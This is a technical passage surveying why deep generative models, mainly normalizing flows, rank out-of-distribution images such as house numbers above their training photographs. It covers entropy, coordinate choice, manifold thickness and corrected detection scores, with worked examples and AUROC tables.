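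The argument that CIFAR-10's photographs are more complex than SVHN's house numbers, and so have higher entropy, is only qualitative because entropy is hard to estimate in many dimensions. The Glow scores from 2018 allow a rough estimate. A flow's average score on its own kind of data equals the data's entropy plus a KL divergence. If both flows fitted their own data perfectly, their scores of 3.464 and 2.057 bits per dimension would be the entropies of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, making SVHN's entropy 2,996 nats lower. The CIFAR-10 flow scored SVHN at 2.389 bits per dimension, which is 0.332 above SVHN's assumed entropy and implies a KL divergence of 707 nats. Together, these two terms put the CIFAR-10 flow's average score about 2,290 nats lower on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, which matches the observed gap.

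### Coordinates can reorder densities

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more general objection to density scores. They argue from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an input counts as anomalous should not depend on which invertible coordinates describe it. For example, a photograph remains the same if its brightness is stored on a different scale. Such a change of coordinates preserves the probability of every event, but the change-of-variables formula shows that it can change an input's density.

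As a one-dimensional example, suppose a factory makes cubes whose sides s range from 1 to 3 cm with density s/4, so larger cubes are more common. Each cube can be described by its side, the area of one face or its volume. Any one of these determines the other two, so all three carry the same information. The density for area or volume is s/4 divided by the rate at which that measurement changes with the side, which is 2s for area and 3s² for volume.

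| Measurement | Density at the 1.5 cm cube | Density at the 2.5 cm cube | Flagged at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.375 | 0.625 | Sides below 1.18 cm |
| Face area | 0.125 | 0.125 | No ranking possible |
| Volume | 0.056 | 0.033 | Sides above 2.93 cm |

The detector that measures side lengths flags the smallest cubes, and the one that measures volumes flags the largest. Both use the exact density and raise the same number of false alarms.

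Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. Suppose the density is positive everywhere on a region without holes or dents. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible change of coordinates that stretches or squeezes only one coordinate can make the density at every point equal that score. In two or more dimensions, another change of coordinates swaps the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. For flows, this second result implies that many different maps turn the same data into the same standard Gaussian but send different inputs near the origin.

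Ordinary pixel values can cause the same problem. In one of their examples, nearly all pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The shades of black cover a thousand times as much colour space as white, so both have a density of about 0.001, while the dark grey has a density of 0.0001. A density threshold between these two values flags the dark grey pixels, which a viewer would hardly notice, and accepts the white ones.

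The choice of coordinates therefore builds an assumption about anomalies into any detector that thresholds density. Le Lan and Dinh cite Bishop's 1994 interpretation, in which the threshold compares the density of normal data with a uniform density. The detector behaves as if anomalies were spread evenly over the chosen coordinates. For the cubes, these are side lengths or volumes. For images, they are pixel values, and nearly all combinations of pixel values look like random noise. Flows detect noise images easily, but house numbers and plain grey images occupy a tiny part of pixel space, so they fit this assumption very poorly.

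The choice of coordinates also changes the Gaussian result. In polar coordinates, which describe a point by its radius and a set of angles, the density gains a factor of r³⁰⁷¹ and peaks at a radius of about 55.4. The half-spread anomalies then score about 977 nats lower than normal inputs instead of 1,152 higher. In the decomposition, the KL divergence is still +977, because invertible changes of coordinates don't affect it. The entropy difference goes from −2,129 to nearly zero, because entropy differences for continuous data depend partly on the coordinates.

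### The case that the models are wrong

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, find it more plausible that house numbers have zero density in the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs than that they have a high density, since they would not expect to draw a house number from that distribution even with infinitely many samples. The supports of the two distributions, the regions where each can produce samples, would then be disjoint. A perfect density model would detect every house number, and would still do so after any change of coordinates, because a density of zero stays zero. On this view, models rank house numbers above photographs because they wrongly assign density outside the true support of the photographs.

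The error can be small, as the earlier example of a density with 1% of its probability misplaced showed, and it can be even smaller when there are fewer anomalies. With a million equally likely photographs and 100 house numbers, a model that moves 0.01% of its probability onto the house numbers makes each of them slightly more probable than any photograph, and its log-likelihood on photographs drops by only 0.0001 nats. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smooth images do occupy a smaller volume, because far more combinations of pixels form a texture than a smooth surface.

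They also criticize the typical-set account directly. If the supports of the two datasets overlap, no method can separate the datasets without error, and a wrong model can detect anomalies better than the right one. To show the second point, they treated a published Glow as the true distribution of images and trained another Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second Glow fitted the samples worse than the exact density did (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but separated them better from celebrity faces (an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96).

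These consequences are awkward for the typical-set account but do not refute it. Overlap between two distributions rules out perfect detection, but the errors can still be too rare to observe. In the example, both Gaussians cover the whole space, yet a boundary at radius 40 separates them with an error rate below e⁻²⁰⁰.

Their objection to the typical set itself is harder to answer. In 100 coin flips that each come up 1 with probability 75%, typical sequences have about 75 ones. The all-ones sequence is atypical, but it is about 850 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one of those 75-ones sequences in the typical set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. The typical set is therefore not the only small set that holds nearly all the probability, so these properties alone don't make it the right definition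 of normal.

Rejecting the empty interior of the Gaussian shell catches the half-spread anomalies and causes essentially no false alarms. But a detector could reject countless other improbable regions with just as few false alarms. Choosing the interior makes sense only if anomalies are likely to fall there, which is again an assumption about the anomalies.

Zhang and colleagues prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. Any detector that reduces an input to one score cannot detect anomalies that only redistribute probability among inputs with equal scores. In their example, they take samples from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and rotate each one about the origin onto the line where both coordinates are equal. Each sample keeps its distance from the origin, so both density and typicality perform at chance, even though all the anomalies lie on one line.

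Later papers summarize this work in conflicting ways. Kim and Yoon cite it as showing that the inversion can occur even with a perfect model. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, report that Zhang and colleagues attribute the inversion to poor model fit. The original paper does include results in which perfect models fail, but these depend on overlapping supports, and Zhang and colleagues use them to argue that overlap is implausible. They attribute the image failures to poor model fit, as Kamkari and colleagues report.

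### Matching the explanations to the evidence

A flow's density is exactly the density of its own samples, so a test that uses those samples has no estimation error. Kamkari and colleagues trained flows with spline coupling layers and measured how well likelihood separated anomalies from images the flows generated and from real test images.

| Training data | Anomalies | AUROC, generated images as normal | AUROC, real images as normal |
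|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.014 | 0.063 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.148 | 0.146 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.970 | 0.987 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.007 | 1.000 |

In the first three rows, inversion occurs without a mismatch between the model and the normal data. Images generated by the CIFAR-10 flow have lower likelihoods than house numbers, even though the flow's density is exactly right for the generated images. Kamkari and colleagues take this as evidence against the misestimation account.

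The last row supports that account, however. If a flow matched its training data, generated and real images would have the same likelihoods and the two AUROCs would agree. For handwritten digits they are 0.007 and 1.000. The flow gives its own digits much lower likelihoods than real ones, so it must spread its probability well beyond the real digits. The experiment shows that an exactly known density can rank anomalies the wrong way round, and that at least some of these flows fit badly. It does not show how the true density of photographs would rank anomalies, because a flow's samples are not photographs. The result also depends on the flow. The generated images in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had higher likelihoods than most celebrity faces, while those from the CIFAR-10 flow of Kamkari and colleagues usually had lower ones, with an AUROC of 0.239.

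With synthetic data, researchers can compare a flow's density directly with the true one. *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior* (De Bruin, 2024) trained simple affine coupling flows on correlated Gaussians in 10 to 100 dimensions, then scored nearly 300 altered versions of the data. Both causes appeared, under different conditions.

When the test data had the same centre but a smaller spread, the flow's log-densities stayed close to the exact ones, so the high scores were correct, as in the example with half the spread. When the test data had a different centre and different correlations, the flow gave them far too much density. In 50 dimensions, de Bruin set lower and upper limits that accepted 97.5% of normal inputs. With the exact density, these limits rejected 98% of the outliers on average. With the flow, they rejected far fewer, because its scores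 for outliers overlapped heavily with those for normal data. In 100 dimensions, the flow even scored the outliers slightly higher than data from its training distribution. The exact density would have worked here, so the failure was due entirely to estimation error.

Simple images can also have high densities without being anomalies. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) gives log-probabilities for 50,000 ImageNet test images under a density model that is not a flow. These values form two peaks, and the one at higher density consists of greyscale photographs, which belong to the dataset. The true density of photographs may well be high for plain images too. If one photograph in a million were almost uniform in colour, the rarity of such photographs would lower their log-density by only log 10⁶, or 13.8 nats, while their concentration in a small volume could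 raise it by thousands.

Changes of coordinates cannot explain every failure. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values instead of densities, and an invertible relabelling leaves those probabilities unchanged. Yet PixelCNN also gives higher probabilities to house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not carry over directly to discrete data, although choosing how to discretize the data raises a similar problem. The entropy decomposition covers both densities and discrete probabilities, but it holds for any model, so it cannot show whether the model is at fault. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if the supports were disjoint and the model perfect, KL(Q‖P_θ) would be infinite and house numbers would score minus infinity on average. Their actual average score is finite, so poor fit may be part of the explanation.

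Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the supports are disjoint, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs makes their density positive everywhere. Noise does have this effect, but it doesn't make the density high at house numbers. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level and a house number differs from the nearest photograph by ten levels in every value. Its log-density is then roughly 150,000 nats below that of an ordinary noisy photograph.

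Data alone probably cannot settle the true density at house numbers. By the rough estimate above, house numbers occupy e²⁹⁹⁶ times less volume than photographs, and the flow gives them a density e²²⁹⁰ times higher, so it assigns them only about e⁻⁷⁰⁷ of its total probability. Even if that share is correct, no collection of photographs will ever contain a house number. An engineer with only normal data therefore cannot tell whether the true share is e⁻⁷⁰⁷ or zero, and if it is zero, correcting the error would improve the likelihood of photographs by too little for any benchmark to detect.

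Training against known anomalies can still correct the ranking, as it did for Kirichenko and colleagues' flow. Zhang and colleagues repeated that experiment with PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, and found that the correction did not lower the likelihood of normal images.

### Comparing the density with a stated alternative

Dividing the normal density by r(x), the density of a specific alternative, removes the dependence on coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Suppose defective cubes have sides spread evenly between 1 and 3 cm, which gives a density of 0.5. The ratio for the 1.5 cm cube is then 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. If the cubes are measured by volume instead, the two densities are 0.0556 and 0.0741, and the ratio is still 0.75.

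The entropy of the incoming data cancels too. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the average log-ratio over any dataset Q is KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P_θ), where R is the alternative distribution. In the Gaussian example, if the alternative is the true distribution of the anomalies, the log-ratio averages −977 for anomalies and +2,479 for normal inputs, which puts them in the correct order with a gap of 3,456 nats. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more anomalies from that alternative at the same false positive rate.

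In practice, both densities come from models, and Zhang and colleagues point out that if the two models overrate smooth images in the same way, taking the ratio also removes much of that shared error. The success of likelihood-ratio detectors on images is therefore compatible with both the entropy account and the misestimation account. The success of typicality tests is also compatible with both, because these tests reject scores that are too high whether or not the scores are correct.

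The ratio requires an alternative distribution that describes the anomalies, and if that distribution is wrong, the ratio can do worse than the plain density. Suppose a detector uses the half-spread Gaussian as its alternative, but the actual anomalies have twice the normal spread. Plain log-density would average 4,608 nats lower for these anomalies than for normal inputs and would catch them all. The log-ratio rises with distance from the origin, so it averages about 16,300 for the anomalies and 2,479 for normal inputs, and the detector accepts all the anomalies.

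## Data that fill few of their dimensions

Unlike the Gaussians in the previous section, photographs may not spread out in every direction of their space. Different lighting or a slightly different camera angle turns one photograph into another, but almost any other change to the pixels only adds noise. According to the manifold hypothesis, such data lie on or near a manifold, meaning a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional counterpart, within the space of all pixel values. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions along it. If this is lower than the number of coordinates, the manifold has zero volume, just as a curve in the plane has zero area. A flow always spreads its probability over the full space, so it can approximate such data but never match them exactly.

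### A density squeezed onto a curve

Suppose the data lie evenly along a curve of length 1 in the plane. A model can put its probability in a narrow band around the curve, with a Gaussian cross-section of standard deviation ε. If the curve bends gently, the density at each data point is about 1/(ε√(2π)), which is about 40 for ε = 0.01. Halving ε doubles the density and adds 0.69 nats to every log-likelihood. Because the curve has no width, the model can always narrow the band further, so the likelihood has no maximum.

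A second model gives 90% of its probability to the left half of the curve and 10% to the right. If its band is as wide as the first model's, this mistake lowers its average log-likelihood by 0.51 nats. If its band is half as wide, it gains 0.69 nats, so its average is 0.18 nats higher than the first model's, even though nine in ten of its samples fall on the left.

When data lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, a full-dimensional model can push their likelihood to infinity while learning the wrong distribution on that manifold. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) calls this manifold overfitting and proves that the wrong distribution can be any smoothly spread distribution on the manifold. The proof adds Gaussian noise to the wrong distribution, which gives a full-dimensional density. As the noise shrinks to zero,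 the density converges to the wrong distribution but grows without limit at every point of the manifold, including the real data points.

The theorem does not imply that training will follow such a sequence, and at any fixed width the correct proportions still give the highest likelihood. In a small test, the researchers trained a variational autoencoder on data with 70% of the points at 1 and 30% at −1. When they rounded each output to the nearer value, only 53% were 1.

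Held-out likelihood normally exposes overfitting, because new data miss the spikes that a model has put on its training examples. Here the new data lie on the same curve, inside the same narrow band, so the second model keeps its 0.18-nat advantage. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (a survey by Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends judging models of such data by their samples. That doesn't help someone building a detector, who needs the densities themselves.

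### The likelihood instability theorem

The survey also proves that extreme densities are unavoidable when a model learns the right distribution. Let M be the smallest closed set that holds all of the data's probability, and suppose it has zero volume. Let p₁, p₂, … be the densities of any sequence of full-dimensional models that converges to the data distribution, in the sense that their samples become indistinguishable from the data. Then, as t grows,

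lim inf p_t(x) = 0 for almost every x outside M

sup { p_t(x′) : ‖x′ − x‖ < r } → ∞ for every x in M and every r > 0

The first line means that at almost any point away from the data, the density repeatedly gets arbitrarily close to zero. The second means that in any ball around a data point, however small, the highest density grows without limit, although the peak may not be exactly at the data point.

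The theorem assumes nothing about the architecture or the training objective, and M can consist of several manifolds of different dimensions. No regularizer can therefore keep a model's densities bounded as the model converges to such data. The density must also drop from enormous to almost nothing within a tiny distance of M. A flow can do this only by stretching and squeezing space so strongly that rounding errors spoil its inverse. The survey cites experiments by Behrmann and others in which computers could not accurately invert trained flows.

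Densities that approach zero at almost every point away from the data do not guarantee that a detector will work. "Almost every" allows exceptions on any set of zero volume, and house numbers form such a set if they lie on a lower-dimensional manifold of their own. A sequence of models could therefore learn the distribution of photographs perfectly in the limit and still give every house number an ever higher density.

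Low intrinsic dimension is much less of a problem for generating samples. Dahal, Havrilla and colleagues (2023), in *On Deep Generative Models for Approximation and Estimation of Distributions on Manifolds*, study networks that turn a few random numbers directly into points on a manifold, without defining a density over the full space. When training minimizes the Wasserstein distance, the average error shrinks at least about as fast as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d the intrinsic dimension, regardless of the number of coordinates. By this bound, cutting the error to a tenth would take about 10³⁰⁷² times as many examples if the data filled all 3,072 dimensions. If d is 30, it takes about 10³⁰ times as many, which is still far too many.

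### How thickness dominates the density

Real images probably lie near a manifold rather than exactly on one. Suppose they have 3,072 coordinates, with a spread of 1 along 30 directions and 0.01 along the other 3,042. Their typical log-density is then higher than that of data with unit spread in every direction by 3,042 × log 100, or about 14,000 nats.

Small differences in thickness then outweigh large differences in how common inputs are along the manifold. If the manifold is 10% thinner around one kind of input than around another, and both kinds scatter across it as the model expects, the first kind scores 320 nats higher. Making an input a million times rarer along the manifold lowers its log-density by only 13.8 nats, which a 0.45% reduction in thickness would cancel. The gap of 2,290 nats between house numbers and photographs would require the manifold to be 2.1 times thinner around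 house numbers than around photographs.

Training controls the manifold's thickness only near the training data. If a flow makes the manifold 10% too thin around normal inputs, their log-likelihood falls by 36 nats, so training tends to correct the error. Training doesn't correct the same error around house numbers, because they aren't in the training data.

### Adding noise to the training data

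Adding Gaussian noise gives the data a full-dimensional density with a finite maximum, so neither theorem applies to the noisy data. Dequantization noise has a similar effect. An image's probability cannot exceed one, so its average score over the noise cannot fall below 0 bits per dimension. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 in 2018 scored 0.589 bits per dimension on a uniform grey image, fairly close to this limit.

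A finite peak can still be very sharp. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a 30-dimensional manifold gives the case above, with its 14,000 nats. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Deep Generative Models*, tested whether noise of about this size helps in practice. They trained flows with and without it and tried two ways of removing it from the samples. The first, Tweedie's formula, moves each sample x to x + σ²∇log p(x), where σ is the noise level. The second gives the flow the noise level as an input during training, then sets it to zero when sampling. The table shows the average FID over three runs, where lower is better.

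| Images | No noise | Noise only | Noise, then Tweedie's formula | Noise level as an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 137.2 | 103.2 | 105.6 | 87.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 110.5 | 72.3 | 70.6 | 73.3 |
| SVHN | 231.9 | 222.0 | 224.2 | 206.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 222.7 | 222.9 | 222.8 | 225.4 |

Adding noise clearly improved the samples on both greyscale datasets. It made no difference on CIFAR-10, and on SVHN the results without noise varied too much between runs to tell whether it helped. The researchers suspect that the noisy density was still too sharply peaked to learn.

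Later flows use more noise. *From Core to Detail* (2026) draws fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 at every training step, which also stops the flow from memorizing individual examples. Its experiments used levels from 0.01 to 0.5, and above that range noise begins to hide important structure. The noise can also fade during training. *Generative modelling of multivariate geometric extremes using normalising flows* (2025) cites evidence from Tran and others that this greatly improves density estimates. But by the end of training, the flow then has to match a density as sharply peaked as it was without noise.

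Adding noise could help a detector by evening out the manifold's thickness. Suppose the manifold has a thickness of 0.01 around photographs and 0.0047 around house numbers, which gives the gap of 2,290 nats. Adding noise of 0.05 to both makes the thicknesses 0.0510 and 0.0502, and the gap shrinks to about 46 nats. House numbers would still score higher, but by little more than the normal spread in scores of about 39 nats. The FID experiments measured only sample quality, so they do not test this prediction.

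### High density with almost no probability

Kamkari and colleagues use thin manifolds to explain likelihood inversion. Like Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, they argue that images of house numbers can have a high density but almost no total probability. They measure simplicity by intrinsic dimension instead of entropy, and assume that the manifolds of normal and unusual images do not overlap.

The paper illustrates the idea with two Gaussians in three dimensions. One represents normal data and is shaped like a sheet, with spread σ in two directions and a much smaller spread ε in the third. The other represents anomalies and is shaped like a wire, with spread σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The wire has a small share δ of the model's total probability. If σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the density at the centre of the wire is ten times that at the centre of the sheet, but only one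 sample in a thousand comes from the wire.

This would also explain why inversion depends on which dataset the flow is trained on. Photographs vary in more directions than house numbers, so they take up more volume. If a flow trained on house numbers gave photographs a higher density, it would have to give them a large share of its probability, and it would then generate photographs. A flow trained on photographs can give house numbers a high density without giving them much probability, but this doesn't explain why it does. For that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the earlier finding that flows learn to predict pixels from their neighbours.

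### Estimating the dimension from a trained flow

To test the account, they needed the intrinsic dimension around a single image, including images unlike the training data. Most estimators need many similar examples, which a detector does not have for anomalies. They therefore took the estimate from the flow itself, using the Jacobian of the map from latent vectors to images. Its singular values s₁, …, s_D measure how far this map stretches a tiny ball of latent vectors along D perpendicular directions. They should be large along the manifold and tiny across it. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the number of singular values above a cutoff τ:

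LID(x) = number of i with sᵢ(x) > τ

The volume term in the log-likelihood is −Σ log sᵢ(x), so it depends on the same singular values as the local intrinsic dimension (LID). The LID only counts the wide directions, while the volume term also depends on how thin the others are. The LID takes a lot of computation because it requires the singular values of the full D × D Jacobian, whereas coupling layers make the determinant easy to compute.

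To set the cutoff τ, the researchers first estimated the average dimension of the training data with local principal component analysis, which counts the directions in which an image's nearest neighbours vary appreciably. They then adjusted τ until the flow's average LID on 80 training images matched this estimate. In tests on synthetic data with 800 coordinates and between 50 and 200 intrinsic dimensions, the flow's estimates stayed at the true value over a range of cutoffs.

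### A detector with two thresholds

Their detector flags an input if its log-likelihood is below one threshold or its LID is below another. The table gives AUROCs for flows with spline coupling layers. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets, and Tiny ImageNet contains small, varied photographs.

| Training data | Anomalies | Likelihood alone | Both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
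| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.485 | 0.491 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The second threshold largely corrects the best-known inversions without worsening results on the pairs that already worked. It helps little when the anomalies are about as complex as the normal images, as with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The same method gave similar results on diffusion models, including 0.944 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

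These AUROCs are optimistic, however, because for each false positive rate, Kamkari and colleagues took the best detection rate that any pair of thresholds achieved on the test set. Choosing thresholds this way requires knowing which images are anomalies. Either threshold can be set so low that it never flags anything, so the combination should always do at least as well as the better of its two scores. In the four pairs for which they report LID alone, the combination did no better than that. LID alone reached 0.936 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.951 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, the same as the full detector. With the datasets swapped, LID alone scored 0.014 and 0.006, and the full detector's performance came entirely from likelihood.

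An engineer without examples of anomalies would have to divide the false positives between the two tests in advance, perhaps 2.5% each, and would probably catch fewer anomalies than the table shows. The choice of second score matters. When the researchers replaced LID with the steepness of the log-density, another sign of a sharp peak, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was only 0.722.

The choice of cutoff, τ, also matters. The AUROC on that pair was about 0.73 with either of two fixed values of τ, instead of 0.936. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, it stayed between 0.951 and 0.961 for all three choices.

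### Whether dimension is the right measure

Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of images vary widely, but nearly all are far below the number of pixels. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) applied three estimators to CIFAR-10 images with 1,024 values each and got 9, 26 and 28. The same estimators gave 37, 13 and 29 for MNIST, so they disagree about which dataset has the higher dimension. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight methods on images of the handwritten digit 1. Seven gave values between 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85.

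Some results support the ordering that Kamkari and colleagues need. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) estimated a higher dimension for images of clothing than for images of digits, with clothing at about 40 even at 12×12 pixels. But noise can distort such comparisons. *3L-D* (2026) reports that in its dataset of video frames recorded in progressively dimmer light, the estimated dimension rose as the images got noisier, even though they showed less of the scene.

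The difference in dimension is also too small to explain the size of the inversion. With the spreads of 1 and 0.01 used above, each missing dimension raises the log-density by 4.6 nats, so house numbers would need about 500 fewer dimensions than photographs to produce a gap of 2,290 nats. Even if the spreads differed by a factor of 22,000, which gives 10 nats per dimension, house numbers would need 229 fewer. The three estimates of CIFAR-10's dimension are all below 30. Most of the gap must therefore come from how thin the other directions are, which a count of wide directions does not measure. Kim and Yoon's experiment supports this, because adding faint noise to house numbers thickened the manifold and reversed the ranking.

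When Kamkari and colleagues used the detector to tell generated digits from clothing, the AUROC rose from 0.007 with likelihood alone to 0.999 with both thresholds. This requires clothing to have a lower LID than the generated digits. But the score of 0.006 for LID alone means that clothing has a higher LID than real digits. The generated digits therefore appear to have a higher LID than either kind of real image, so the measured LID partly reflects how badly the flow fits, not just how simple an image is.

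Inversion also occurs where neither squeezing nor manifold overfitting is possible. The shift-only Glow cannot squeeze space harder around house numbers, but it still ranks them above photographs. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note in their 2024 survey that models of whole-number pixel values cannot have manifold overfitting, because probabilities cannot exceed one. PixelCNN, which is such a model, also ranks house numbers above photographs.

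Work on diffusion models also supports the more general idea that an image can have a high density and almost no chance of being generated. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that searches for the images with the highest density under a diffusion model. It found cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures that had much higher likelihoods than ordinary samples but that the usual samplers do not produce. These images appeared even when the training data contained none like them. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) uses the negative log-density to measure how much detail an image contains, and adjusts it to generate simpler or more detailed pictures.

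## Corrected scores on the image failures

Since 2019, researchers have kept the trained flow and changed the score they compute from it, for example by comparing its density with a second one or by flagging likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. Unlike the new masks and narrower networks that Kirichenko and colleagues tried, these corrections don't change the flow, and most need less computation than estimating the intrinsic dimension around each image. Many detect images of house numbers, but some of those then miss anomalies that are more complex than the normal images, even though plain likelihood detects such anomalies well.

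The table shows AUROCs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN in both directions. Most of these scores date from 2018 to 2020, and their original results are now outdated. Osada and colleagues compared several of them in 2024, and Kim and Yoon tested most of them again in 2026 with Glow and ResFlow. A dash means the researchers did not report the combination.

| Score | CIFAR-10 flow, SVHN anomalies: 2024 | 2026, Glow | 2026, ResFlow | SVHN flow, CIFAR-10 anomalies: 2024 | 2026, Glow | 2026, ResFlow |
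|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | – | 0.08 | 0.03 | – | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Ratio to a model of perturbed images | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Ratio to a model of general images | 0.75 | – | – | 0.95 | – | – |
| Compressed length subtracted | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Typical latent radius | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Typical log-likelihood | – | 0.49 | 0.89 | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
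| Ensemble of models | 0.75 | – | – | 1.00 | – | – |
| Latent density and compressed length | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The choice of flow matters almost as much as the choice of score. Every corrected score in the 2026 test does reasonably well in both directions with ResFlow, but only the combination in the last row does with Glow.

### Dividing by a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the density p(x) with the density p₀(x) from a background model:

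score(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

A low score marks an anomaly. The ratio is meant to remove the part of the likelihood that comes from features shared by normal inputs and anomalies. The researchers found that such features were a problem in DNA data. They trained a model on sequences from known bacteria, but its likelihoods barely separated these from sequences from newly discovered bacteria, with an AUROC of 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on how many of a sequence's letters were G or C, which varies widely among bacteria.

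If an input splits into a background and a meaningful part that are independent of each other, and both models fit the background equally well, the background terms cancel and only the meaningful part affects the score. To train p₀, Ren and colleagues replace a random 10–20% of the letters or pixel values, which destroys larger patterns but keeps the overall statistics. Training uses no real anomalies, but someone has to choose the replacement rate. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Ren and colleagues tuned it using greyscale CIFAR-10 images as stand-in anomalies.

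Their image experiments used PixelCNN++, which is not a flow. On flows, the ratio's AUROC for house numbers reached 0.85 in the 2026 test but only 0.54 in the 2024 one. The ratio can also make a working detector fail. With ResFlow trained on handwritten digits and tested on clothing, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.979, while the ratio had 0.087.

Schirrmeister and colleagues instead divide by the density from a second flow, trained on images in general. Osada and colleagues tested this ratio on 24 pairs of datasets, and it was the only older score to exceed 0.60 on all of them. Its lowest result was 0.62, for CIFAR-10 against photographs of living rooms. The second flow needs a large image collection that resembles the possible anomalies, and such a collection is easier to find for photographs than for most other kinds of data.

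### Subtracting the compressed file size

A file compressor can take the place of the second model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, use

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the size of the losslessly compressed image and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high score marks an anomaly. A compressor that stores an image in L bits acts like a model that gives it a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, so S is again a likelihood ratio. It requires no anomalies and no further training.

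The score addresses the strong link between likelihood and simplicity. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between compressed size and the log-likelihood from models trained on CIFAR-10 was below −0.9. Serrà and colleagues remark that compressed size alone would detect anomalies about as well or as badly as the likelihood does.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. It helped less with CIFAR-100 (0.582 to 0.736) and Tiny ImageNet (0.663 to 0.716). These numbers are too favourable, because the normal images in the test were the ones the flow had trained on. With held-back CIFAR-10 photographs as the anomalies, the AUROC was 0.618, although a sound detector should have scored 0.5.

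To reverse the order that Glow produced in 2018, the compressor must use at least 1.075 more bits per dimension on photographs than on house numbers. But if the flow is trained on house numbers, subtracting the compressed size makes photographs look more normal relative to house numbers by at least that much. The corrected score then marks photographs as more unusual only if the flow rates them worse than house numbers by more than the difference in compressed size.

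Serrà and colleagues expected a general compressor to predict unfamiliar complex images better than a flow trained on something else. In the 2024 test, however, the AUROC was 0.08, which implies that the flow's advantage over the compressor was usually larger on photographs than on the house numbers it had trained on. A flow that has learned to predict pixels from their neighbours can do so on photographs too, and may do it better than JPEG2000, the compressor in that test. Because the correction makes complex images look more normal, it can hide complex anomalies even though it helps detect simple ones.

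### Testing for typical values

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that normal inputs should lie in the model's typical set, not necessarily where its density is highest. Kim and Yoon test two versions for single inputs:

- |log p(x) − average log p over normal data|
- |√D − ‖f(x)‖|, the distance of the latent vector from the radius where samples of a standard Gaussian concentrate

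Both flag values that are too high or too low, and both need only normal data. On house numbers, the radius version scored 0.93 with ResFlow but only 0.65 with Glow. With ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on celebrity faces, it scored 0.38, compared with 0.63 for plain likelihood.

Its worst result was an AUROC of 0.006, for ResFlow trained on digits and tested on clothing. A score that low means that almost every clothing image was closer to the theoretical radius, √D, than almost every digit, so the flow evidently did not map digits to that radius. Measuring the usual radius on held-out digits, instead of assuming √D, would probably have avoided this failure.

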